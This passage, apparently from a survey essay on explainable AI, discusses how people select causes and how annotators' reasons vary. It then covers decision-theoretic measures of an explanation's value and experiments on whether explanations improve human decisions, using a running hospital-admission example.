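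"Normal" also has several meanings. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) lists what happens most often, what morality requires, what an institution's policies allow, and how an organ or a machine is supposed to work. It cites a 2008 study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong in which people with different views on abortion also differed about how abnormal it was to take insufficient care of a fetus, which could lead them to name different causes for the same miscarriage. People who agree on what happened may therefore choose different causes because they disagree about how someone should have behaved.

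### One admission, two questions

Suppose a hospital admits patients only if they have high lactate and live alone, and on Tuesday it admits a man who meets both conditions. He had also come in on Sunday, when his lactate was normal, and the doctor had sent him home. If his daughter asks why the hospital admitted him on Tuesday but not on Sunday, the answer is his lactate, because he lived alone on both days.

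A woman in the next cubicle on Tuesday had lactate just as high, but she lives with her husband and the doctor sent her home. If she asks why the man got a bed and she did not, the answer is that he lives alone. The two questions have different answers, even though both are about the same decision the hospital made about him under the same rule.

Philosophers call such explanations contrastive because they explain why one thing happened and not another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) quotes a test from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why P happened and not Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case without Q. High lactate passes this test for the daughter's question because the man did not have it on Sunday. Sunday works here like the baseline of an attribution, and Shapley values computed against that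 baseline also attribute the whole difference to lactate.

A contrast can leave more than one reason. If someone asks why the hospital admitted this man and not a healthy man who lives with his family, the admitted man's lactate level and the fact that he lives alone both distinguish them. A contrast also does not settle what the decision should get right. If the woman asks why the man *needs* a bed more than she does, the two doctors who define need differently will still give her different answers.

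### What the listener can change and already knows

People may also choose a cause because they can do something about it. Woodward considers the idea that a selected cause tells the listener which factor would be best to change. This can conflict with the preference for rare events. Forest rangers cannot prevent lightning, but they can clear dry leaves, so they might reasonably blame the leaves for a fire. Woodward finds that this idea fits many experimental results but not all, and that people sometimes choose a cause that would not be the most useful to change.

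A hospital social worker who can arrange home visits may want to hear that the patient lives alone. A doctor looking for an infection may find the patient's lactate level more useful. Neither needs to hear what they already know, such as a fact true of every patient on their ward.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) use the question "Why is that car red?" to illustrate how a good answer depends on who is asking. In a physics class, a good answer mentions the wavelengths of light that the car reflects. Police who have been looking for a blue car want to know that someone painted it. A friend who knows that the owner dislikes red may want to hear that the dealer had no other color. All of these answers can be true, but most would be useless to the wrong person. Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason becomes an explanation only if it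 is relevant to the purpose of the question and helps the listener act in a more informed way.

Other influences are harder to justify as useful. *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models' causal judgments with people's, summarizes evidence that people tend to blame actions more than failures to act, and later events more than earlier ones.

### How this research reached AI

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced many computer scientists to social-science research on explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that Miller and others had checked a reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers used this research. Mittelstadt and colleagues take three main findings from the survey: people's explanations are contrastive, they select a few causes from many, and they are social, meaning the explainer adapts them to what the listener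 believes and can follow.

Explainable AI methods also select features, usually those with the most statistical weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a feature's relevance also depends on the listener's interests and expectations. They recommend systems that let people ask for a particular contrast and dispute the answer. They acknowledge that some philosophers, such as David-Hillel Ruben, doubt that every causal explanation involves a contrast, but their proposal requires only that people often want one.

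They also warn that an explainer can abuse the freedom to choose which features to mention. A company might explain a refusal by the applicant's postcode when the postcode is a proxy for a legally protected characteristic, and the explanation could still be literally true. Adapting an explanation to its listener can therefore make it more helpful or more misleading, and the listener may not be able to tell which.

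### When people give both a label and a reason

Experiments on causal selection mostly use short stories whose outcome is not in dispute. To see how reasons vary with answers, researchers have asked people for both.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with the inference task that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. An annotator reads a caption and a statement, and decides whether the caption makes the statement definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Later the same annotator judges the same statement against the photograph the caption described. The team used 225 caption-and-photograph pairs, and five people judged both versions of each. They gave a one-sentence reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6 for every judgment.

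Showing annotators the photograph, which contains details that its caption leaves out, reduced disagreement for 63 pairs but increased it for 85. One caption read "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the statement was that a hunter is posing with his dog. From the caption alone, all five annotators chose "neutral". When they saw the photograph, they relied on different parts of it. One chose "entailment" because the man was hunting, two chose "contradiction" because he was shooting and not posing, and two stayed with "neutral".

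Riedler and colleagues then took the 170 pairs for which the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed. For each of the five annotators, they compared the reason given for the caption with the reason given for the photograph, which made 850 comparisons:

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 explanations were too short or vague to classify. The study gives an example of each pattern:

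- **Same label, same reason.** An annotator chose "neutral" both times because nothing showed how old a girl was.
- **Same label, different reason.** An annotator chose "contradiction" for the caption because the girl was playing, not learning a new program, and again for the photograph because her parents were not in it.
- **Different label, same reason.** An annotator could not tell whether a scene was in Colorado. For the caption this led to "neutral", since it could be Colorado, and for the photograph to "contradiction", since there was no evidence that it was.
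- **Different label, different reason.** An annotator first left open whether a balloon ride was a city tour, and rejected the idea after seeing the photograph.

Annotators kept their label in 234 of the 248 comparisons where they kept their reason (94%), but kept their reason in only 234 of the 391 where they kept their label (60%). Each comparison is between one person's judgments of two kinds of evidence, so these percentages don't measure agreement between people judging the same evidence. They also leave out the pairs for which disagreement did not change, so they may not be typical even of this task. But they do show that a person can keep the same label while changing the reason for it.

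### Whether shared reasons predict shared answers

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared people who had judged the same text. They used the 500 items from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' VariErr dataset and 122 from another called LiveNLI. A trained annotator sorted more than 3,300 explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. One kind is "absence of mention", where the text does not provide the information. Another is "inferential knowledge", where the reader draws on what is usually true in the world. A second annotator sorted 100 explanations from each dataset and mostly agreed with the first.

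The team looked at four people from each dataset who had judged many of the same items. When all four chose the same label in VariErr, any two of them used the same kind of reasoning 76% of the time. In LiveNLI the figure was 62%, not much higher than the 54% for items where the four had used all three labels.

In both datasets, shared reasoning predicted a shared label better than a shared label predicted shared reasoning, as measured by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Part of the difference may come from the categories. Most explanations in the "absence of mention" category go with the label "neutral", so two people who both give that kind of reason will probably choose the same label.

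The categories are also broad. Two doctors who both relied on inferential knowledge might be thinking of different facts, one about infections and the other about families. Doctors may therefore agree less on particular features than on the kind of reasoning.

In one LiveNLI item, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. Annotators judged the claim that the hunches were unrealistic. Two gave the same kind of reason, that the text did not settle the matter, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Two others also chose "contradiction". One argued that an author who plans to write about a subject probably knows something about it, and the other thought that the author had given evidence for the hunches.

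### Stable habits of explanation

If these differences came from passing inattention, they would tend to average out over many judgments. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether each annotator has a lasting pattern by training a classifier to recognize which of VariErr's four annotators had written a given label and explanation. Explanations of the same item tend to resemble each other, so the researchers first removed as much of the item text's influence as they could from each explanation's numerical representation.

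The classifier was trained on 250 items and tested on the other 250. From a single label and explanation, it identified the annotator 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the team averaged groups of 50 labels and explanations by the same person. The pattern was stronger in a second dataset, in which four people judged how closely sentences paraphrased each other.

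The classifier may have used more than the annotators' reasons, since some annotators choose "neutral" more often than others, write longer explanations or use more words like "might". But Hong and colleagues found that VariErr's annotators also differ in their reasoning. One relied on inferential knowledge in about 14% of explanations and another in about 30%. So at least part of what distinguishes an annotator seems to be a habit of choosing certain kinds of reasons, and collecting more explanations from the same person would not remove it.

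### Using human reasons to judge machines

Researchers often want a list of correct features for scoring a machine's explanation. The annotation studies suggest that people's agreement on the answer does not provide one. The two doctors could both admit a man with high lactate who lives alone, one because he is ill and the other because nobody can look after him. Their hospital would record one label, "admitted", with no sign that their reasons differed. If a researcher had kept only one doctor's reason, a machine's explanation that gave the other reason would lose marks.

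Collecting reasons from both doctors would help, but the combined list still could not be used to test faithfulness. People leave out what they think their listener knows, and a model may use those features. For example, doctors might not mention the patient's age even if the model relies on it. People can also be wrong about how they made their own decisions. Besold and Uckelman note that many people are good at inventing rationalizations after the fact.

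Still, some reasons are plainly wrong. A doctor who cites high lactate when the patient's lactate was normal is mistaken about the record. The annotator who thought the author had given evidence for the hunches seems to have misread the sentence, which mentions only ideas about what the evidence would be. A reason can also fail to support its label. The instructions in the study of captions and photographs defined "contradiction" as a statement that was definitely false, so a lack of evidence for Colorado should have led to "neutral". Riedler and colleagues suggest that the annotator may have understood the label differently, which may explain the choice but doesn't make it fit the written definition.

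Human judgments can therefore rule out some explanations, as they did for Weber-Genzel and colleagues, even if they cannot establish a single best one. If no competent doctor would accept a patient's record number as a reason for admission, an explanation that cites the number is either wrong about the model or shows a problem with the model.

Entailment tasks resemble professional decisions in that people apply a few labels to incomplete evidence, the boundaries between the labels are partly unclear, and people can disagree while feeling sure of themselves. When annotators split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was still 4.67 out of 6, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous.

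But most of the 21 annotators in that study were students, and none of them faced consequences for a wrong answer. Doctors and loan officers share training and written rules, which may make their reasons more alike. They can also order another test or ask another question before they decide. However, they disagree about targets and payoffs that hardly arise when someone judges a caption. A doctor who may have to defend her decision in court might also choose the reason that is easiest to defend. The percentages from entailment tasks are therefore a poor guide to how often two doctors who agree on an admission would give different reasons for it.

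## When an explanation can be called useful

If people's own reasons cannot provide a list of correct features, a hospital might instead judge its software's explanations by whether doctors who see them make better decisions than doctors who do not. Guo and colleagues build on this idea by defining an explanation's worth as the improvement it brings to a specified decision. They criticize researchers for measuring other things, such as faithfulness or how clear people say an explanation is.

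### The value of information

Guo and colleagues start with the value of any piece of information. Let V be a signal, meaning anything the decision-maker can observe before she acts. Let s be the state, a the action and u(a, s) the payoff. Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. After seeing V, she works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average payoff over all cases is

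$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_V\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Without a signal she must choose the same action for everyone, and the best she can do is

$$R_\varnothing=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

The value of information is the difference, R_V − R_∅.

In the admission case, suppose admitting a patient has a value of 1 if he is a true case and 0 if he is not, while sending him home always has a value of 0.3. As in the biopsy example, the doctor should then admit anyone whose probability of being a true case is above 0.3. The average probability is 0.20 for intensive care or death and 0.25 for a return within 7 days, so a doctor who knows nothing about individual patients sends them all home, which gives a value of 0.3 per patient.

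Suppose she learns each patient's lactate and the target is intensive care or death. She admits the half with high lactate, whose probability of that outcome is 0.35, and sends the others home. Her average payoff is ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.325, so learning lactate is worth 0.025. Learning who lives alone is worth nothing because it does not change the probability. If the target is instead a return, patients who live alone have a 0.375 probability of returning, and learning who lives alone is worth ½ × 0.375 + ½ × 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.0375.

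| What the doctor learns | Value if the target is intensive care or death | Value if the target is a return |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.025 | 0 |
| Living alone | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Both | 0.025 | 0.0375 |

Knowing a patient's lactate has no value for a decision based on returns, even though lactate affects the probability of a return. Patients with high lactate have a 0.275 chance of coming back, and other patients have a 0.225 chance. Both are below 0.3, so the doctor sends everyone home whether or not she knows their lactate. If sending a patient home yielded 0.25 instead of 0.3, learning lactate would be worth 0.0125. A feature can therefore have a positive Shapley value but no value for a particular decision.

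The value of information is never negative for an ideal reasoner. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes this result to a 1967 theorem by Good and lists its conditions, one of which is that the choice of action does not affect the state. That condition matters when the state concerns a patient's return to the hospital, because an admitted patient cannot go home and come back. The state therefore has to be whether he *would* come back if sent home.

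### Three measures of an explanation

Guo and colleagues first define the theoretic value of explanation, R_X − R_∅, where X stands for all the features. In the admission case, this is 0.025 or 0.0375, depending on the target. It is the same for every explanation method because it measures how much anyone could gain by telling patients apart. If it is close to zero, no explanation is likely to help much, and researchers can check this before recruiting participants.

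To compare methods, they divide this value into the part the explanation provides by itself and the part that still has to come from the features. A printout showing only whether each patient lives alone would provide all of the 0.0375 for returns and none of the 0.025 for intensive care or death.

The second measure, the human-complementary value, accounts for what people already do without the explanation. Suppose a doctor working without it admits exactly the patients who live alone. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions could tell who lives alone. Nothing else helps predict returns, so the features add no value there. Her decisions carry no information about a patient's risk of intensive care or death, so for those outcomes the features can still add the full 0.025. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues,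 2025) notes that a value can be low either because the new information reveals little about the state or because the person already uses it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems themselves. Newer systems may predict better on their own, but the important question for a doctor is how well she could decide by combining the prediction with her own judgment.

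The third measure is the behavioral value, which is the average payoff that people actually get with the explanation minus what they get without it. Researchers can estimate it by giving the explanation to some people at random. Suppose the software prints lactate as the main reason, and the same doctor responds by admitting everyone with high lactate and nobody else:

| | Intensive care or death | Return |
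|---|---|---|
| Her payoff before | 0.25 | 0.3375 |
| Her payoff after | 0.325 | 0.2875 |
| Behavioral value | +0.075 | −0.05 |

Her behavior would change in the same way whichever target the hospital had chosen, but a researcher would call the explanation helpful under one target and harmful under the other.

The gain of 0.075 is also three times the theoretic value of 0.025, which can happen because the doctor was originally doing worse than if she had sent everyone home. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, since just telling people how common the outcome is could have improved their decisions.

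### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. Call the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. The software computes Z from the features and the prediction, so two patients with the same X and Ŷ always get the same Z. Learning Z therefore cannot change the probability of any state:

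$$P(s\mid X,\hat Y,Z)=P(s\mid X,\hat Y)$$

She would take the same action with or without the explanation, and so

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

Their own proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that if someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state, the original signal is at least as useful for every decision. Anyone with the features and the prediction can produce the explanation, and anyone who also has the explanation can ignore it, so the features and prediction are equally useful with or without it. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs does not need the prediction either.

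The proof assumes that the ideal reasoner has read every feature the model used and knows how often each combination of features occurs with each state. Consistent with the proof, a doctor who has not opened a patient's record can learn from the printed reasons that the patient's lactate is high. Any further benefit must come from the doctor's limits as a reasoner.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation could help. The first perceives the features imperfectly. A tired doctor, for example, may overlook one blood value among two hundred, and an explanation could draw her attention to it. The second knows the probabilities but does not reliably choose the best action. An explanation could help this second reasoner judge whether the prediction is right and how far to follow it. Guo and colleagues also consider someone who knows nothing about how the features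 or the predictions relate to the state. An explanation could help this person only by giving direct information about the state, such as the chance that the prediction is correct.

### What happens without a definite state

All of these calculations assume a definite state. The same decisions give the doctor a gain of 0.075 on one target and a loss of 0.05 on the other, and an average of the two would be meaningful only after someone had decided how much each target should count.

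*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) limits its advice for researchers in the same way. It examines 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice and sets aside 7 that collected only perceptions or subjective appraisals, such as how fair a system seemed or whether people liked a movie recommendation. For the rest, it argues that researchers can call a decision bad only if they gave participants enough information to identify a good one, including how it would be scored. If an experimenter told doctors only to "admit patients who need it", the doctors would have to guess what she meant by "need", so differences between their answers would not be evidence of bias.

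Some critics worry that giving people one clear set of values to aim for suppresses reasonable differences between them. Hullman and colleagues answer that a vague task doesn't reveal those differences either, because nobody can tell which task each person thought they were doing. Researchers can study what people value directly, as long as they don't also grade the decisions. This is a fair answer for a laboratory, but a hospital has to grade its doctors' decisions even if they disagree about need.

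When there is "ambiguity about how to best define the decision problem", Guo and colleagues propose computing the value of information for every payoff function in some class and reporting the lowest result. In their appendix, the class consists of simple functions that differ in a threshold μ, the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. These functions are enough to compare two signals, because if one signal is at least as valuable as the other at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every payoff function.

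The formula for the worst case is flawed as printed because it lets μ take any value from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0, a doctor would admit anyone with the slightest chance of being a true case, so information would hardly ever change her decision and could not raise her payoff. The lowest value of information is therefore always zero, and the analyst has to narrow the class first. Suppose doctors agree only that the payoff for sending a patient home should be between 0.1 and 0.3. If the target is intensive care or death, learning lactate is then worth at least 0.025.

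A more serious limit is that the appendix varies the payoffs but keeps the state fixed. Its example is doctors who penalize missed diagnoses differently in younger and older patients but agree on what counts as one. This does not help the two doctors who define need differently. Learning who lives alone is worth nothing at any payoff if the target is intensive care or death, but it can be worth 0.0375 if the target is a return.

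An analyst can get around the limit by putting both outcomes into the state. Let admission be worth w for a patient who would enter intensive care or die, and 1 − w for one who would come back. The dispute about the target then becomes a dispute about the weight w, and the analyst can look for the worst case over w. Learning lactate alone is worth nothing if w is one third or less, and learning only who lives alone is worth nothing if w is about 0.43 or more, so each feature by itself has no value in the worst case. Learning both is worth at least 0.0156 whatever the weight, with the minimum at w = 0.75, so doctors who disagree about the weight can still agree that knowing both features would help.

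This works only if every acceptable definition can be stated in terms of observable outcomes. The third doctor's definition is that treatment in the hospital would do the patient more good than care at home. That compares two outcomes for the same patient, and the hospital can observe at most one of them.

An explanation could also help doctors define the state itself. If the software prints "lives alone", the doctors may realize that they disagree about whether living alone should matter, and then settle on a definition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* calls this "value refinement", meaning that people specify their existing commitments more precisely. The framework of Guo and colleagues would not count this benefit, because it measures improvement on a decision whose state is already given.

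### What an explanation can teach someone without knowledge of the task

The ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation because she already knows so much. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion about people at the other extreme, who know nothing about the task. They distinguish three things that a person might want to understand:

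- the task, meaning the true label for each case
- the model, meaning the label it predicts for each case
- the model's errors, meaning the cases in which those two labels differ

They assume that the software derives its explanation from the model alone. Their first theorem is that such an explanation can help a person understand the model when the prediction is hidden. Their second is that the explanation cannot improve her understanding of the task or of the model's errors once she has seen the prediction, unless we assume something about her intuitions. They use "intuitions" to mean any knowledge or belief about the task, correct or not.

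In the causal diagram used to prove the second theorem, the true label is connected to the case, and the explanation comes from the case and the model. The explanation is therefore independent of the true label, given the case and the model. Someone with no ideas of her own about the task can do no better than follow the prediction.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. The software highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labeled as sports. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports label, but unlike a human reader, it doesn't know what basketball is and so can't tell whether the association is right.

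Intuitions can make an explanation useful in two ways. A person may spot an error because she already knows, for instance, that a feature is irrelevant or that the model uses it in the wrong direction. She may also learn something new about the task by working out why a highlighted feature matters. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, because the fakes were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street.

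In the theorem, "intuitions" covers everything a person knows about the task, which makes the result less surprising. The theorem also assumes that the prediction is the best the model can give, so the explanation can't add useful information. Real software may not meet this condition. For example, if it shows only "admit" and attributions that sum to the patient's score, a doctor can see from the sum that the patient barely passed the threshold, so the prediction is less certain than it looked.

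Still, the theorem helps explain why an underspecified target makes explanations harder to use. Suppose the software prints "lives alone" as its main reason for admitting someone. The doctor who ties need to illness will see this as a sign of error, while her colleague will find it reassuring. Both are using their intuitions as Chen and colleagues describe, but about different tasks. The theorem assumes that every case has one true label.

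### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation contributes to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI system's answer. Complementary performance means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their clearest example is a maze. The system says whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and highlights one if it says yes. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking a highlighted one is quick. A person can accept the answers that pass this check and work on the rest herself, so the pair can do well even if the system is less accurate than she is. The check can prove that a path exists but not that there is none, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one runs through a wall.

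The same style of explanation can let a person verify an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't verify that a movie review is favorable, because the reviewer may go on to say that the movie was terrible. Fok and Weld add that the system can be right for the wrong reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

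For a single decision, they consider verification more important than faithfulness. A highlighted path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, even if the system found its answer in some other way. But many decisions depend on things nobody can know at the time. A doctor can check that a patient's lactate is high, but not whether the patient would come back within 7 days if sent home. If the hospital has not defined what counts as needing admission, even waiting a week would not show whether the patient needed it.

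### Judging reliance by outcomes or by strategy

Researchers often describe the goal of an explanation as "appropriate reliance" on the system. Fok and Weld distinguish two meanings of the phrase. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if she accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, she relies appropriately if she accepts advice when she should expect the system to do better than she would.

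They prefer the second meaning, partly because the first depends on luck. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the system gives the same advice on both, and only one borrower repays. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the loan officer had no way to tell them apart. Jessica Hullman made the same complaint in a 2023 blog post, writing that someone who correctly judges that the system is more likely to be right than she is, and follows it, may be accused of overreliance if the system happens to be wrong.

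People can also differ greatly in performance even when their outcome-graded reliance is perfect. Fok and Weld imagine two people classifying images. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right. They accept its correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. Avery is then right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases and Blake in 55%, although both rely on the system almost perfectly.

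Strategy-graded reliance removes luck but still needs a target. The doctor who admits people who live alone, for example, has software that recommends admission for those with high lactate. If the target is intensive care or death, the software's choices have an expected score of 0.325 and hers 0.25, so she should rely on it. If the target is a return, her choices have an expected score of 0.3375 and the software's 0.2875, so she should not. A colleague would have to choose a target before judging whether she relies on the software too much.

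### Whether verification is necessary

Guo and colleagues object that Fok and Weld's claim is too narrow. They argue that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the state, and that an explanation can help without doing so. For example, a notice that a model has been unreliable does not verify any particular prediction, but it may lead a doctor to give more weight to her own observations.

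This objection seems right in principle, since the doctor's decisions could improve even though she has verified nothing. The two sides also use different standards. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over how people perform without the explanation, whereas Fok and Weld want the person and the system together to do better than either alone. An explanation that raised a doctor's accuracy from 60% to 70% would meet the first standard but fail the second if the software alone reached 80%.

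Fok and Weld also allow for degrees of verification and accept that an explanation can help by exposing a serious flaw, as when a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung. If "verify" covers any evidence about whether an answer is right, the notice about reliability might also count, but the claim would then rule out much less. The claim is more informative as a prediction that explanations will seldom produce complementary performance unless they make checking an answer much easier than finding it.

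### Uses that have a definite truth of their own

Some uses of an explanation do not require anyone to define need. One is predicting what the model will do. The state is then the model's output on some altered case, for example whether the software would still recommend admission if the patient's lactate were normal, and anyone with access to the model can find out by running it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures success at this by the simulatability gain:

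$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{with explanation}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

Here accuracy is the share of altered cases for which a predictor correctly anticipates the model's output. The predictor can be a person or another model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. The gain can be negative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that confident but often wrong explanations misled the stronger predictors.

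Guo and colleagues treat the ability to predict a model as only a proxy for usefulness. That is fair if the prediction serves no purpose, but a prediction can be useful in itself. For example, a nurse who has to find beds may want to know which patients the software will recommend admitting after their next blood test, whether or not its recommendations are good.

Another use is finding faults in a model. Chen and colleagues explain that a developer often knows the right answers for her test cases, so when an explanation helps her understand the model better, she also learns where and why it goes wrong. In an audit, the state may be a fact about how the model was built, such as whether a language model learned from toxic comments. In this example from Guo and colleagues, the experimenters know the answer because they trained the model themselves.

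A model's use of a patient's record number is clearly a fault. There is also a definite answer to whether a model uses the fact that a patient lives alone, but people can call this a fault only after deciding whether living alone is a reason for admission.

A person may also want to change or contest a decision about herself. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) studies lenders that explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest attributions. An applicant may be unable to change some of those features, such as her age, or unable to change them enough to get the loan. The paper calls explanations that list only such features "reasons without recourse".

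Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the probability that the applicant would get the decision she wants by changing that feature. Suppose she could reduce her debt by any of ten equally weighted amounts, and the model would approve her after three of these reductions. The score for debt is then 0.3. The lender can compute this score from the model without knowing whether she would have repaid the loan.

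But the lender may not want to give her this information. Hullman's post describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg, who distinguished cooperative settings, in which everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. A lender has little reason to show rejected applicants how to get a different answer with minimal changes. Since attribution methods give different results, the lender can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation don't account for this problem.

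An applicant can also get a different answer from the model without showing that its first answer was wrong. To argue that the lender should have approved her as she was, she needs to know what the lender counts as a bad loan. She might be likely to miss one payment but still repay everything with interest. The model's refusal could then be correct if a bad loan is any loan with a missed payment, but mistaken if it is one that loses the lender money.

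## What experiments with human decision-makers have found

To measure whether explanations improve decisions, researchers usually choose cases whose right answers they already know, so that they can score each participant. They might ask people to spot fake hotel reviews that the researchers paid someone to write, or to guess from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. A doctor's judgment that someone "needs admission" can't be checked against a recorded answer, so it is much harder to use in an experiment.

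### Tasks that participants could not solve

A task can have a known answer and still be an unfair test if participants lack the information to identify a good decision. Hullman and colleagues checked for this problem in 46 studies from computer science conferences between 2018 and 2021. The task had a definite answer in 39 of them, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI system. Only 10 of these studies gave participants a well-defined problem, and 3 of the 10 did so in only some of the conditions they compared. Another 4 reported too little detail to tell.

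Only 7 of the 39 studies judged decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. If a study pays participants mainly for avoiding missed diagnoses but judges them on overall accuracy, someone who does what she was paid to do may look biased.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented experiment on election forecasts. Participants are assigned a candidate, see a forecast and say whether they would vote. They earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election, but their votes cost nothing and do not affect the result, so neither choice is better than the other. The fictional researchers still conclude that one display "leads to better voting decisions" because people who see it respond more to how close the race is. If the researchers charged for voting and explained how the simulation worked, the best choice would be never to vote, and the share who voted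 would mainly measure confusion.

These faults weaken claims that people are biased more than they weaken simple comparisons between groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that if researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI help, a difference in average accuracy can still show that the help had an effect.

### Explanations compared with predictions alone

An early comparison of this kind found little benefit from explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, recruited 300 people online. Half predicted whether people in census records had high incomes, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule that gave a sufficient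 reason for the prediction, as in the hospital alarm example.

On the income task, people who saw predictions did better than people who worked alone, but adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation significantly changed accuracy. The team chose its sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model. Ten of the 14 had seen no explanation and four had seen one, but these numbers are too small to show that explanations made people less likely to outperform the model.

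According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 370 studies of decisions made with AI help, roughly half of which provided explanations, and found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Because a meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, explanations could still help with some tasks and do harm in others.

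Guo and colleagues found such a difference when they reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), they judged whether reviews of books and beers were favorable. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy, compared with seeing the prediction alone:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
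|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of important words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Favorable book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to +0.01 | All within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Favorable beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 | All within −0.03 to 0.01 |

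A heatmap highlights words in the text. For deceptive reviews, all three confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lie above zero. For the other reviews the effects were tiny, and one kind of highlighting made people slightly less accurate on beer reviews.

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to what people could do without explanations. Participants were poor at detecting deception, so they had a lot to gain from explanations. In the other task, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers first test people without explanations and then choose explanations that supply what they lack.

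### The random heatmaps

The random heatmap is harder to explain this way. It highlighted randomly chosen words, which showed nothing about how the model had reached its prediction, and anyone could already read those words in the review. Yet it raised accuracy by 0.07, about two thirds of the gain from the heatmap of important words.

The two intervals overlap, but that does not show that the choice of words made no difference. If the two estimates are independent, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the real heatmap's advantage over the random one between −0.02 and 0.08. If both were compared with the same group of people, and the groups were of similar size, the range narrows to roughly zero to 0.06. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage from highlighting the right words, and also with an advantage almost as large as the random heatmap's effect.

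One possible explanation is that any highlighting makes a prediction look better supported, so people follow it more often. If the model is better at the task than they are, their accuracy will rise even when the highlighted words are irrelevant. The highlighting might also have made people read more carefully. The reanalysis does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because, if highlighting mainly makes people more willing to follow a model, it will do harm when the model is worse than they are.

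The result also makes it difficult to judge an explanation by its benefits. Suppose a hospital's doctors made better decisions after its software began showing reasons for its scores. The hospital could not infer that the software was showing the right features, since the doctors might have improved just as much with other features. To find out, it would need to compare the software's reasons with randomly chosen ones, which it could do more safely with old records than with current patients.

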